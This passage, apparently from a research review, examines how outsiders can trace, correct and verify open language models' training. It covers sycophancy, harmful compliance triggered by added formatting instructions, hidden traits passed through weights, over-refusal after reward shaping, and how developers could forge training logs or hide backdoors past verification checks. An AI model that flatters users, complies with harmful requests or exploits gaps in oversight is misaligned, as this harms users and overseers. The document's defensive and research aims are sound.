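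Counting examples also doesn't capture how preference training works, since Blank and colleagues reversed its effect without changing the text. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the models that wrote much of the example data had also been through preference training, and outsiders cannot trace a behaviour back through those models because their pipelines are closed.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, suggest how both teams could be partly right. They tested 741 checkpoints from the training histories of 30 open models on moral questions, and separated how much a model yields to pressure from which questions it yields on. The overall tendency to yield usually appears before post-training. In the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, user pressure raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 points at the end of the first pre-training stage, and by 59 points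 about 2,000 steps into mid-training, when instruction-like data enters.

Preference training, a later stage, mostly determines which questions a model gives way on under pressure. Huang and Cai predicted these questions for the finished Tülu 3 8B, starting from its behaviour without pressure. Adding results from the model's own preference-stage checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while adding results from a sibling model with the same base removed only 19%. An auditor who wants to know where a model is vulnerable therefore needs that model's own intermediate checkpoints, which most makers of open-weight models don't release.

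### Reading the weights directly

If people could read weights as programmers read code, they would need the training data much less, and downloadable weights might be enough to explain a model's behaviour. Researchers have made some progress towards this. A network consists of many small units, called neurons, which respond more or less strongly to each token. The usual view is that a single neuron mixes unrelated concepts, so researchers built tools such as sparse autoencoders to separate them. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this view in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open model have a single main function, if one counts a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. Anthropic researchers similarly reported in November that a neuron seldom contributes two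 unrelated concepts at the same time.

Even if the estimate holds for other models, it describes only individual neurons. A refusal or a false biography comes from many neurons acting together, and knowing what each one does is not enough to show how they combine. Anthropic's interpretability team, which has full access to the company's models, has lowered its ambitions on this point. Jack Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, and that the team would turn to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team has had more success in translating a model's internal activity into plain text. Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, but Lindsey wrote that they are not reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

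For some questions, the weights are a better source than the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identified a student model's hidden trait from how its weights changed during fine-tuning, without access to the training text. No reader could have seen the trait in that text. This method requires the weights from before and after fine-tuning, which is another reason to publish checkpoints. Internal activity also helped Huang and Cai predict where a model would yield, but the model's previous checkpoint was a better predictor.

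### Predicting behaviour before anyone has seen it

Most of these explanations came from noticing a behaviour and then searching the data for a plausible source. A corpus of trillions of tokens contains a plausible source for almost anything, so predicting behaviour in advance is a harder test. Three teams could predict how a model will behave on questions that nobody has yet asked it. The first would get the data and the training recipe but not the model. The second would get only the weights and a limited number of questions to ask. The third would assume that the model behaves like others of its size. If the first team did best, that would show that published data helps explain a model's behaviour. If it did no better than the third, that would cast doubt on the claim that open data lets people see why a model behaves as it does.

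Existing work partly shows how to predict a model's behaviour from its data in advance. Blank and colleagues' formula uses only facts about the teachers, which a developer could measure before training starts. They fitted it to students they had already trained, but the result for a dataset with a mixture of teachers then fell close to the same line. Huang and Cai predicted answers to held-out questions, but from checkpoints rather than data. The Georgia Tech team could extend its study by predicting how much extra literature would improve social reasoning and then training a model to test the prediction. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* argues that neither influence scores on one benchmark nor an unlearning test can establish such an improvement in advance.

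Researchers could also plant known causes in a training run, as the KAIST group did, and ask others to find them without telling them what to look for. Much of this is affordable, since Blank and colleagues trained more than forty student models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Learning whether the predictions hold for much larger models would be harder. The K2 Horizon models that share a corpus and a recipe are the obvious place to test this.

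## Whether outsiders can correct a model through its pipeline

An outsider who has traced a fault to particular training examples can try to fix it by removing them and training the model again. Three research teams have tried this with Ai2's models, because Ai2 publishes its training examples and a copy of each model from before every training stage. Two of the teams made models less willing to answer harmful requests. The third tried to remove seven habits from Olmo 3 and succeeded only with its refusals. All three could change how a model handles harmful requests, but whether the method works on other behavior is disputed.

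### Bad pairs in OLMo 2's preference data

The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assistant normally refuses harmful requests. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that it sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction about form, such as a word limit. They gave the model 120 such requests, a hundred times each, and a second language model judged about 7.6% of the replies harmful, compared with almost none before preference training. Safety tests usually leave out such instructions, so they would miss this fault.

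The problem came from how Ai2 built the preference data. For each question, Ai2 collected answers from a pool of 20 language models, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded them. The answer with the highest grade became the preferred one, and another, picked at random, became the rejected one. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused it.

To find these pairs, Xiao and Aranguri used the model's internal activity, the thousands of numbers that it computes for each token. They ran every answer through the model as it stood before preference training and averaged the activity over the answer's tokens. Then they made two subtractions, writing a(x) for the average activity on answer x:

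change = a(new answer) − a(old answer)

pair = a(preferred answer) − a(rejected answer)

The old answer is what the model wrote before preference training, and the new answer is what it wrote afterwards. Since preference training pushes a model from rejected answers towards preferred ones, a pair that points in the same direction as the change probably contributed to it. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

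score = (change · pair) / (|change| × |pair|)

Cosine similarity runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). If the activity had only two numbers, a change of (3, 4) and a pair of (4, 3) would score 0.96 (24/25), while the same change and a pair of (−4, 3) would score 0.

The same comparison had revealed the fault. Xiao and Aranguri scored a few hundred random real user questions against a few hundred random pairs, grouped the results and read the groups. One showed the model learning to put headings in bold, another showed longer replies to greetings, and a third contained the harmful requests. They then averaged the change over 150 requests that triggered the fault and scored all 378,341 pairs. This took 12 hours on one high-end chip and cost about $30. Scoring the pairs by gradients would have cost $320, and having a language model rate their toxicity would have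 cost $500.

Finally, they repeated the preference training on altered data. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8% of the total, cut harmful replies from 7.6% to 2.9%, a fall of 63%. Removing 30,000 random pairs cut harmful replies only to 6.7%. Keeping the highest-scoring pairs but swapping their labels, so that the refusals counted as better, cut harmful replies to 1.7%, a fall of 78%.

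After the swap, the score on school mathematics fell from 72.5 to 68.2, and the model more often refused harmless questions that sound dangerous. Swapping 30,000 random pairs also cut harmful replies, to 5.0%, so some of the 78% reduction probably came from weakening preference training in general. The random swap hurt mathematics too, but removing pairs did not. The new method's advantage is mostly its $30 price. With the same number of removals, the language-model judge got harmful replies down to 3.6%, and it did better than the new method when the team removed only 3,000 pairs.

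Xiao and Aranguri got the largest improvement from a cruder method, in which they counted how many of the suspicious answers each of the 20 models had written and dropped every pair from the worst four. With one version of the ranking, this cut harmful replies to 1.2% without hurting performance in mathematics. An outsider can do this only if the developer records which model wrote each answer. Blank and colleagues needed the same record to explain sycophancy.

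### Changing what preference training rewards

Xiao and Aranguri found the fault after training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict such faults beforehand. The team, most of it at the interpretability company Goodfire, worked with Dolci, the preference pairs from which Olmo 3 Instruct learned. Their method has four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder splits the model's activity on each answer into thousands of features, and the software groups features that tend to occur together into 814 clusters, such as one for refusals.
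2. The software sorts the pairs into 512 groups by what the two answers are about, ignoring which answer won.
3. In each group, it measures how much more often a cluster appears in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and subtracts the same figure for the rest of the data.
4. It keeps only differences that point the same way in two separate halves of the data.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on Dolci and compared its answers before and after. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the clusters shifted. Another version of the method, which predicts how the model will respond to one kind of question, accounted for 58%. Both tests used questions from Dolci, so they are weaker evidence about how the model responds to questions unlike those it was trained on.

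One prediction, that Dolci would make models more compliant with harmful requests, held in Llama and in both sizes of Olmo 3. The preference data for the 70-billion-weight Tülu 3 had the same effect. The table gives the average percentage of harmful replies on a set of safety tests.

| Model | Before preference training | After | After, without the worst 5% of pairs | After, with reward shaping |
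|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 21.7 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4 | 19.7 | 5.0 | 0.3 |

The worst pairs are those in which the preferred answer most clearly complies and the rejected one most clearly refuses. Reward shaping keeps every pair and instead changes the quantity that training tries to make small:

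loss = −log σ(βΔ + λ(s₁ − s₂))

Ordinary preference training has only the first term in the brackets, where Δ measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, and β is a fixed scale. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. In the added term, s₁ and s₂ measure how strongly the preferred and rejected answers express refusal, and λ is a negative number. If the preferred answer complies and the rejected one refuses, the added term is positive, so the loss is small and training changes the model little. If the preferred answer is the refusal, the added term is negative and training changes the model more.

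Besides correcting faults, the team used reward shaping to make a model more playful, and to make its creative writing more poetic while leaving other answers almost unchanged. But shaping can also make a model too cautious. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 complied with 98% of harmless requests that resemble attacks after ordinary preference training, 93% after the team dropped the worst pairs, and 80% after reward shaping. Its general ability hardly changed. The team reported the best of several settings for the two smaller models, which makes their results look better, but tried only one setting of filtering and one of shaping for the two larger ones.

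Ai2 (2026) presents the study as a demonstration of what its full open pipeline makes possible. That is right for the Olmo rows in the table, which required Ai2's checkpoints and preference pairs. But for much of the rest, namely its predictions and its experiments on narrow habits, Goodfire used Llama, whose pre-training text Meta has never released. An outsider with open weights and someone else's public preference data could have done those parts.

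### Habits that survived filtering

Rosser and Lee, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, expected filtering to work on ordinary habits too. They chose seven of Olmo 3 Think's habits: bold formatting, giving both sides of a question, citing ethical theories, leaning liberal, agreeing with the Chinese government, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while steering the user elsewhere. All seven were stronger after the model trained on example answers.

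Repeating that stage in full was beyond their budget, so they ran a smaller experiment. They took the 7-billion-weight model as it stood after mid-training and trained a small add-on (LoRA) on about 25,000 example answers, 1% of the published set. Then they ranked the examples by their apparent contribution to each habit, removed the top 10% or 25%, trained a new add-on and compared it with one trained after random removals. Their ranking methods were influence functions, a simple classifier of internal activity, variants of Goodfire's activation comparison, and a language model that read each example.

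For six of the habits, no ranking did reliably better than chance. Only about 0.2% of the examples combine "valid" with words like "feelings" or "concern", yet removing fifty times as many examples did not make the model use such phrases less often. The team also deleted every bold marker from the training text, and the model used bold as often as before. One classifier seemed to reduce talk of ethical theories, but the add-on in that run had barely learned to behave like an assistant.

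Refusal was the exception, since the classifier and the language-model judge both found examples whose removal weakened it. Rosser and Lee also trained an add-on using only coding problems. It leaned liberal and presented both sides much as the full version did, though coding problems would not seem to encourage either. It did not refuse more than before, but refusals returned when Rosser and Lee added the examples ranked highest for refusal.

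A control experiment showed that the rankings could identify harmful data. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice, which make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, with 6,000 ordinary ones. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that the language-model judge ranked worst reduced the rate to zero, and 97% of those examples were financial advice. Influence functions, the most elaborate method, reduced the rate only to 12.2%, compared with 13.9% for random removal. The control was much easier than the real task because half of the data was bad and all the bad examples were of the same kind.

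Bhalla and colleagues also had limited success correcting narrow habits that their tool had found in Dolci. After preference training, Llama invented 412 web addresses across 100 questions asking for resources on sensitive subjects, up from 37. Dropping about 9,700 pairs whose preferred answers contained web addresses reduced this only to 354. Praise for nonsensical physics questions rose from 1.32 to 2.18 on a seven-point scale, and the best fix lowered it to 1.80. The tool had also found a cluster of comic fan fiction in which characters' flatulence kills fish. Removing that cluster had no effect, and the team later found a much larger collection of such stories in the example answers from the previous training stage.

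### Why refusals are easier to correct

Rosser and Lee favor the explanation that most of the habits they studied were already in the model, as parts of a general assistant character that almost any chat training brings out. The coding experiment supports this, as does a test in which they cut off Olmo's answers just before a habit appeared and had the model from before this stage continue them. The earlier model usually showed the habit too. Mid-training, an earlier stage, includes assistant data from Tülu 3, and the fan fiction is a clear case of a trait with a second source earlier in the pipeline. The explanation also fits Yang and colleagues' finding that sycophancy is mostly in place before preference training.

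However, this doesn't explain every failure. In the cut-off test, telling users that their feelings are valid was one of two habits that the model did seem to learn from the example answers, yet filtering failed to remove it. Similarly, preference training clearly raised sycophancy on Blank and colleagues' test, but they could not reduce it with Xiao and Aranguri's method. In both cases, the cause seems to be spread across a great many examples in the data that have no obvious connection with the habit, perhaps sometimes in patterns that no reader could see, as in subliminal learning.

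Rosser and Lee's small-scale stand-in is another reason for caution, because it gave a usable assistant answer to only 49% of the test questions, compared with 98% for the real Olmo 3 Think. Much of what looked like a habit appearing was probably the model learning to answer questions at all. When the team counted only usable answers, the difference between the earlier model and the stand-in shrank, and for some habits it disappeared, which left little for filtering to remove. LoRA may also change what a model picks up from its data, as Nief and colleagues found with hidden preferences. Still, the stand-in responded to filtering for refusals, so its small scale cannot be the whole explanation.

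Refusals differ from the other habits in a way that neither team stresses. Olmo's data contains many examples that reward refusing and many that reward complying, so if an outsider removes the bad ones, the good ones still push the model the right way. This would explain why three of the four models in Goodfire's table were safer after filtered preference training than before it. Few training examples show an assistant declining to use bold or to validate someone's feelings, so removing the examples that encourage such a habit can, at best, leave the model as it was before preference training.

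Filtering should work when a recognisable minority of examples causes the fault, the outsider can rerun the stage that contains them, and the remaining examples train the model against it. When a habit is spread thinly across the data, changing the training recipe looks more promising than searching for examples. Xiao and Aranguri got their best result by dropping whole source models, and Blank and colleagues nearly eliminated sycophancy by swapping which of two models' answers counted as better.

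So far, outsiders have corrected only the post-training stages in this way. None of the three teams tried to remove anything a model had learned in pre-training, such as a false claim about a person or a private address.

### Unlearning after training

The usual proposal for such cases is unlearning, the short extra round of training that the Georgia Tech team used to test its influence scores. It requires only the weights and takes very little compute compared with repeating pre-training. If it worked reliably, outsiders would need the pipeline much less.

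*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) shows that the more often a fact appears in the pre-training data, the harder it is to make a model unlearn it. Researchers had tended to treat all facts alike, whether the fact was that Montreal is in Canada or somebody's phone number. The paper also finds that two common ways of checking whether unlearning worked give different results. A model may assign a low probability to the unwanted text and still produce the fact when someone asks for it, and this discrepancy grows with the size of the model.

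Because unlearning works better on facts that appear rarely, a searchable corpus is useful even to people who never retrain a model. An outsider can use it to count how often a fact appears, estimate whether unlearning is likely to work, and find other phrasings that a test should cover. Someone with only the weights has to guess at these things. A private person whose phone number appeared on two web pages has a better chance of having it removed than someone trying to remove a widespread falsehood.

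Even when unlearning appears to work, it may only hide the material it was meant to remove, which can return with further training. To avoid this, some developers filter hazardous knowledge out of the data before pre-training, but correcting an existing model this way means paying for pre-training again.

### What a rerun costs

Most of the cost of correcting a model comes from retraining it, not from finding the bad examples. Rosser and Lee report that retraining took most of their time and money, even with a small add-on and 1% of the data. Xiao and Aranguri's $30 covers only the ranking, not retraining the roughly 40 models whose results they report.

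The most encouraging cost estimate for a complete rerun comes from *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026). The group, mostly at Tsinghua University, trained models with 2 billion weights from scratch on Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming cards and published the data, code and weights. They estimate that matching Qwen2-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba released in 2024, costs about $4,400. Their best version cost $6,900 and took 17.6 days to train on up to 96 cards.

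| Model that someone would rerun | Estimated computing cost | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B, at the level of Qwen2-1.5B | $4,400 | Luo and colleagues |
| Puro-2B, best version | $6,900 | Luo and colleagues |
| OLMoE (7 billion weights, 1 billion active per token) | $200,000 | Luo and colleagues |
| SmolLM3 (3 billion) | $719,000 | Luo and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Over $1.5 million | Luo and colleagues |
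| Olmo 3 (32 billion) | $2.75 million | Ettinger and colleagues |

The Puro-2B figures cover only one run of the finished recipe, and leave out data preparation, experiments, failed runs, storage, networking and salaries. They are based on a rate of $0.31 an hour for each card. The team calculated this rate by spreading the price of its own machines and their electricity over five years, because Nvidia's licence terms keep these cards out of most public rental. By the team's comparison, a dollar buys about 2.7 times as much computing on its cards as on rented H200 chips, which are made for data centres. The best version would therefore cost roughly $19,000 on H200 chips, if they ran as efficiently. An investment firm supplied the cards, and the engineers modified Nvidia's driver software to make them communicate faster, a change Nvidia does not support.

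A university department can now afford to pre-train a small model several times with different data, and so test whether a correction to the pre-training text survives the later stages. In an early example, Luo and colleagues pre-trained two versions of a model, changing mainly the order of the data and how they averaged the final checkpoints, then gave both the same further training. The two versions still differed in mathematical performance. But correcting a 2-billion-weight model does not correct the 32-billion-weight one that people use.

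Most outsiders who want to correct a larger model will start from one of its checkpoints. If mid-training costs as much per token as pre-training, repeating it would cost roughly $45,000 for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 and perhaps $10,000 for the 7-billion-weight version, because mid-training uses 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the number used in pre-training. Anyone with a gaming card and a day or two can rank preference pairs, as Xiao and Aranguri did on such a card for about $10. A university group can repeat preference training many times for a model of 7 or 8 billion weights. Companies, national laboratories and well-funded institutes can repeat the pre-training of a model with 30 billion weights. Nobody outside the company can do any of this for a closed model, and the makers of most open-weight models do not release the checkpoints and data needed.

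### An experiment that would settle the dispute

Researchers could test the competing explanations on one model, the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, with full training instead of a small add-on. They would choose a few faults in advance, such as harmful compliance, sycophancy, bold formatting and the validation of feelings. For each fault, they would filter the mid-training data, the example answers and the preference pairs, separately and in every combination, and then complete the remaining stages as Ai2 did. That makes eight versions per fault, including the unfiltered one that Ai2 has already published. Each filtered version would need a control with the same number of examples removed at random, and several runs from different random starting points, because the differences may be small.

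If a habit vanished only when the researchers filtered all three stages, Rosser and Lee's explanation would be right, and earlier checkpoints would be essential for correcting a model. If the habit persisted even then, its cause would be too diffuse for filtering to remove, or would lie in pre-training. If filtering only the example answers removed it, the earlier failure would have come from the stand-in method. A further experiment could replace the models that wrote the answers, instead of removing individual examples, to test whether changing the recipe works better than filtering.

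The experiment should also include a team that gets only the finished weights and the same budget, and tries to correct the same faults by ordinary further training or by unlearning. The three studies compared ways of choosing and reweighting training data only with one another, so they show that outsiders can correct some faults through the pipeline, but not that the pipeline is necessary. For refusals, adding a few thousand examples of good behaviour might work as well as removing 30,000 bad pairs. The judges would need to test both corrected models on requests that neither team had seen, check whether they had become worse at anything else, and then train both a little further on unrelated text to see whether the faults returned.

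## Whether outsiders can check that the published pipeline produced the model

Most of what outsiders have learned from Olmo 3's training data depends on that data having produced Olmo 3's weights. Ai2 has little reason to lie about this, but a less scrupulous developer could train on pirated novels and publish a clean corpus alongside the weights as the training data. Outsiders can't check by rebuilding the model, as programmers do with open-source software, even if the developer is honest and they can afford to do it.

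### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Computers keep only a limited number of digits for each number, so they round after almost every operation, and the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits:

(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00

1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01

In the upper line, the computer adds 0.004 to 1.00 and rounds the result, 1.004, back to 1.00. Adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. In the lower line, the computer adds the two small numbers first to get 0.008, then adds 1.00 and rounds 1.008 to 1.01.

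Real chips keep more digits, but training consists largely of very long sums. An ordinary processor adds the numbers in order. A graphics processor (GPU) splits the sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the partial totals in a pattern that depends on its design, so the same numbers give slightly different totals on different machines.

*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes further reasons why platforms produce different results. When multiplying two numbers and adding a third, some chips round only the final result, while others also round the product. If numbers are rounded to three digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0.0001 on the first kind of chip and 0 on the second. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Random numbers also differ, because each platform has its own generator, which turns the same seed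 (its starting number) into a different sequence.

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so small rounding differences carry forward, and two runs that both follow the published pipeline end with different weights. A sceptic who repeated Ai2's training and got different weights couldn't tell whether rounding or a secret dataset was responsible. Most training software offers a "deterministic mode", which makes a computation repeat exactly on the same machine. But an outsider with other chips needs bitwise reproducibility, meaning results that match to the last bit on different hardware.

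An outsider who retrained Olmo 3 from its published data would not get the same weights, even if the arithmetic were perfectly reproducible, because the published data mix is a reconstruction of what the original run sampled.

### Rerunning part of the training

Since an exact match can't be expected, the older proposals require only an approximate one. In proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves checkpoints during training and logs the data and settings that led from each one to the next. A verifier picks a checkpoint, repeats the logged training from there and checks whether the result is close to the developer's next checkpoint. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests that a public trust could use this method to check that developers who borrow its data trained only on that data.

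The verifier needs a definition of "near". Write w₁ for the starting checkpoint, w₂ for the developer's next one and v for the verifier's own result. A common measure is

error = |v − w₂| / average of |v − w₁| and |w₂ − w₁|

where the bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. If both runs moved the weights by about 10 units and ended 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. The verifier accepts errors below some tolerance, which has to be large enough to allow for rounding, and a cheat that changes the weights by less than that will pass.

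A developer can also forge the log. It could claim that the starting weights were random when they were actually close to the finished ones. Or it could write artificial texts whose gradients move the weights to values it chooses, and list those texts as the training data. A verifier who reran the training from such a log would find nothing wrong. Zingg and colleagues consider proof-of-learning too fragile to rely on.

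Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) address these forgeries in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* with a method called proof-of-training-data. The developer computes a hash of the dataset, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The hash, together with a number that the developer picks, determines the starting weights and the order of the data. A forger can therefore no longer choose a convenient starting point. The forger also can't write texts to steer the weights, because changing the texts changes the order in which the model sees them.

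Choi and colleagues also found a way to test whether a model learned from the listed data. A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. The verifier samples the text listed for one stretch of training and checks whether the model's predictions of it improved more by the next checkpoint than its predictions of unseen text. If the developer skipped the text or invented the checkpoint, the extra improvement is missing. On a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, the test detected invented checkpoints, splices between two different runs, and even small omissions of data. With a 1% sample of the data, it took 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

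But this test cannot reveal secret extra text, because the verifier doesn't know what text to try. Rerunning the affected stretch does reveal it, but rerunning every stretch would take as much computation as training the model. The GPT-2 run had 18 stretches. If a developer hid extra text in one of them and a verifier reran two at random, the chance of catching it would be 11%. If the developer spread the text over nine stretches, the chance would be 76%. Unusually large changes in the weights can help the verifier choose which stretches to rerun, but Choi and colleagues concede that their method misses modest additions to a few stretches. The method therefore cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which a novelist or a security researcher would most want to find.

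An outsider can apply these tests to a published model only if the developer has released both the checkpoints and the order of the training data. EleutherAI released both for Pythia, and Choi and colleagues ran their memorisation test on Pythia models of up to a billion weights.

### A signed log of every step

Another approach is to check the training while it happens. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, attach a program to the training software that writes a signed log. For every update, it records a hash of the data, a fingerprint of the weights before and after, and a hash of the optimizer's state (the running averages that set the size of each change). Each entry incorporates the previous one, so nobody can remove or alter an entry later without breaking the chain. The program also replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, to see whether the declared calculation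 gives the recorded result.

On a model with 2 billion weights, the method made training at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. In tests that spread the cheating evenly over the run, it almost always caught undeclared and missing data at any amount large enough to poison a model. Replaying 1% of updates is much less likely to catch cheating concentrated in a few of them. A developer who tampered with k updates would escape detection with probability of about 0.99ᵏ, which is under 1% for 500 updates but 99% for a single one.

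The method also requires trust in the program that writes the log, which runs on the developer's machines. Liu and Sharma scramble its code to make it hard to understand or copy, and they assume that the developer cannot forge its behaviour. They describe this as an engineering trade-off for speed. The assumption seems reasonable for a research leaderboard, their intended use, but a company with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake could hire people to reverse-engineer the program.

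The scheme is attractive partly because it doesn't require publication. The developer of an open-weight model could keep its training data private and use the log to show that the data did not include particular test questions. For that purpose, a reliable log would substitute for an open corpus.

### Open-1B

In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a 1.61-billion-weight model whose training outsiders can check exactly. Gensyn published the training data, the training code, a checkpoint for every hundredth step, a hash of every step, and software that lets anyone replay a step and compare the hash.

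To make the arithmetic agree, Donaghy and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library that performs each calculation the same way on Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors. It adds the numbers in a sum in a fixed order and always rounds a product before adding it to another number. Since Apple's GPUs discard extremely small numbers, RepOps discards them on all hardware. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how the chip divides up the work.

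Training on many GPUs adds another difficulty, because each GPU calculates gradients for its own share of the text and the machines then add them together. Standard software adds them in an order that depends on the size of the cluster. Gensyn instead used a fixed order, adding the gradients from pairs of machines and then adding those sums in pairs. A single computer can imitate this by calculating each of the 48 GPUs' gradients in turn and adding them in the same order.

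The replay also needs the same text in the same order. Ordinary data loaders give a different order if the number of GPUs changes. Gensyn instead defines one stream of text that depends only on the seed and the dataset. It cuts this stream into numbered windows of about 4,000 tokens. With R GPUs, window m goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder of m divided by R. Window 70 goes to GPU 22 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 6 in a cluster of eight, but its contents and its place in the stream stay the same.

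After every step, the software hashes the data, the weights, the optimizer's state and the gradients. An auditor who replays a step from the state before it and gets the published hash knows that the declared data and code produced the next state. Unlike proof-of-learning, this check has no tolerance that a cheat could exploit. If the hashes don't match, anyone else can confirm the mismatch by repeating the step. Engineering problems interrupted the training run several times, and after each restart the team tested the method by comparing the hashes of the repeated steps with the earlier ones.

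Few people could replay all 80,957 steps, so Gensyn proposes dividing them among many volunteers. At the speed Gensyn reached on its own cluster, a typical step would take about 15 minutes on one Nvidia H100, the chip it used. The published checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so auditing a step between two of them presumably means replaying the steps that lead up to it, which could take a day. Replaying the whole run would take one H100 about two and a half years and cost roughly $42,000 at $2 an hour. A university department could pay for that and would then not need to trust volunteers. Volunteers would need to cover nearly every step, because a developer could confine its cheating to a single one.

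Gensyn trained the model for 27.8 days on six machines with eight GPUs each. Without the hashing, its software was 6.8 times slower than ordinary training software on one machine and 5.2 times slower on six. The gap is smaller on six machines because communication between them also slows ordinary training. Hashing added about six seconds to each step, or 21% of the running time on six machines, and Gensyn expects to eliminate almost all of this by hashing on the GPUs. To limit the slowdown, Gensyn did most of the calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which caused instabilities that took some effort to fix.

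Because training was so slow, Open-1B was trained on 400 billion tokens, a tenth as many as Ai2's OLMo 2 1B. It is weaker, averaging 50.1 on a standard set of ten tests, while OLMo 2 1B averaged 61.5 after its own pre-training. On a trivia test, Open-1B scored 30.0 and OLMo 2 1B scored 50.1.

Open-1B is also limited because Gensyn reproducibly trained only the base model, without the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Gensyn's arithmetic library, RepOps, is proprietary, so an auditor has to run Gensyn's own software to check Gensyn's model. Donaghy and colleagues describe the main rules that the library follows, so someone could write an independent version, and agreement between the two would remove most of this worry. Gensyn also has a commercial interest in persuading people that other open models are unverifiable, because it owns a tool that would fix the problem. The rounding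 argument is correct regardless of that interest, and outsiders can test the claim about Open-1B.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof that the declared data produced the weights would let outsiders check the claim without repeating the training, while the developer kept the data and weights private. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, want such a proof to be secure, short, quick to check and practical for the developer to produce. The last requirement is the hardest to meet because existing methods prove the entire run, from the data and the random seed to the final model, as Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) explain in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*.

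Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, put the time needed to prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning at two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. LoRA is easier to prove than full training because it changes only a small add-on to the model. The method in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which ties the proof to a hash of the dataset and a public seed, takes 17 to 31 seconds per step.

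Proofs are slow partly because they use exact whole-number arithmetic, which AI chips are not designed for. A proof must also account for every intermediate value, not just the weights. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights, these values take up about 2.9 terabytes in total. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite an estimate that proving a full training run would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training. At that rate, a proof for Olmo 3 would cost over $1 trillion. They also point out that the GPUs didn't use this exact arithmetic, so the proofs cover a close approximation of the real training.

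In a design published in June 2026, the developer proves only a random sample of the training computation. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and a private description of the model. During training, it publishes hashes of the intermediate results, while a device that the auditor controls records the traffic between the machines. The auditor then picks a step and a few thousand numbers from it, and the developer proves that those numbers follow from the published hashes. If at least 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, the chance that a sample of 4,605 misses all of them is at most about 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or one in 10²⁰.

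Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, and that a proof of concept would take about three years. But they list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is that nobody has used this method to produce a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, which calculates the gradients, for a network of even a million weights. If such a proof is impossible, the design will have to change.

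A more modest kind of proof already works for models of useful size. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer commits to a finished checkpoint, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the checkpoint predicts it. For a model with 13 billion weights, producing the proof takes 131 seconds and checking it takes less than half a second. The proof covers the checkpoint's performance on that text but not its training data, so it wouldn't help someone who suspects that the published corpus isn't the one used for training.

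### Training inside attested hardware

Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and sign a report of what ran there. When training starts, the chip hashes the code it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The code then hashes the training data and the resulting weights, and the signed report includes these hashes. Outsiders can compare the report with the published code, data and weights. If the developer has changed any of them, the report won't match.

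Zingg and colleagues note that the public can check such a report completely only when the developer has published everything, so attested training is an advantage of full openness. Outsiders still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and believe that nobody can break into the sealed area. So far researchers have shown that attested training works for fine-tuning and small models. Nvidia's recent GPUs include similar protections, which may lift this limit.

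A Swiss university may be willing to trust the chip manufacturer, but this is harder for governments that distrust one another, since a few companies make nearly all of the relevant chips. For such governments, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that inspectors record a data centre's network traffic and rerun random samples of the work in facilities with no outside connection. It keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback for when they mature.

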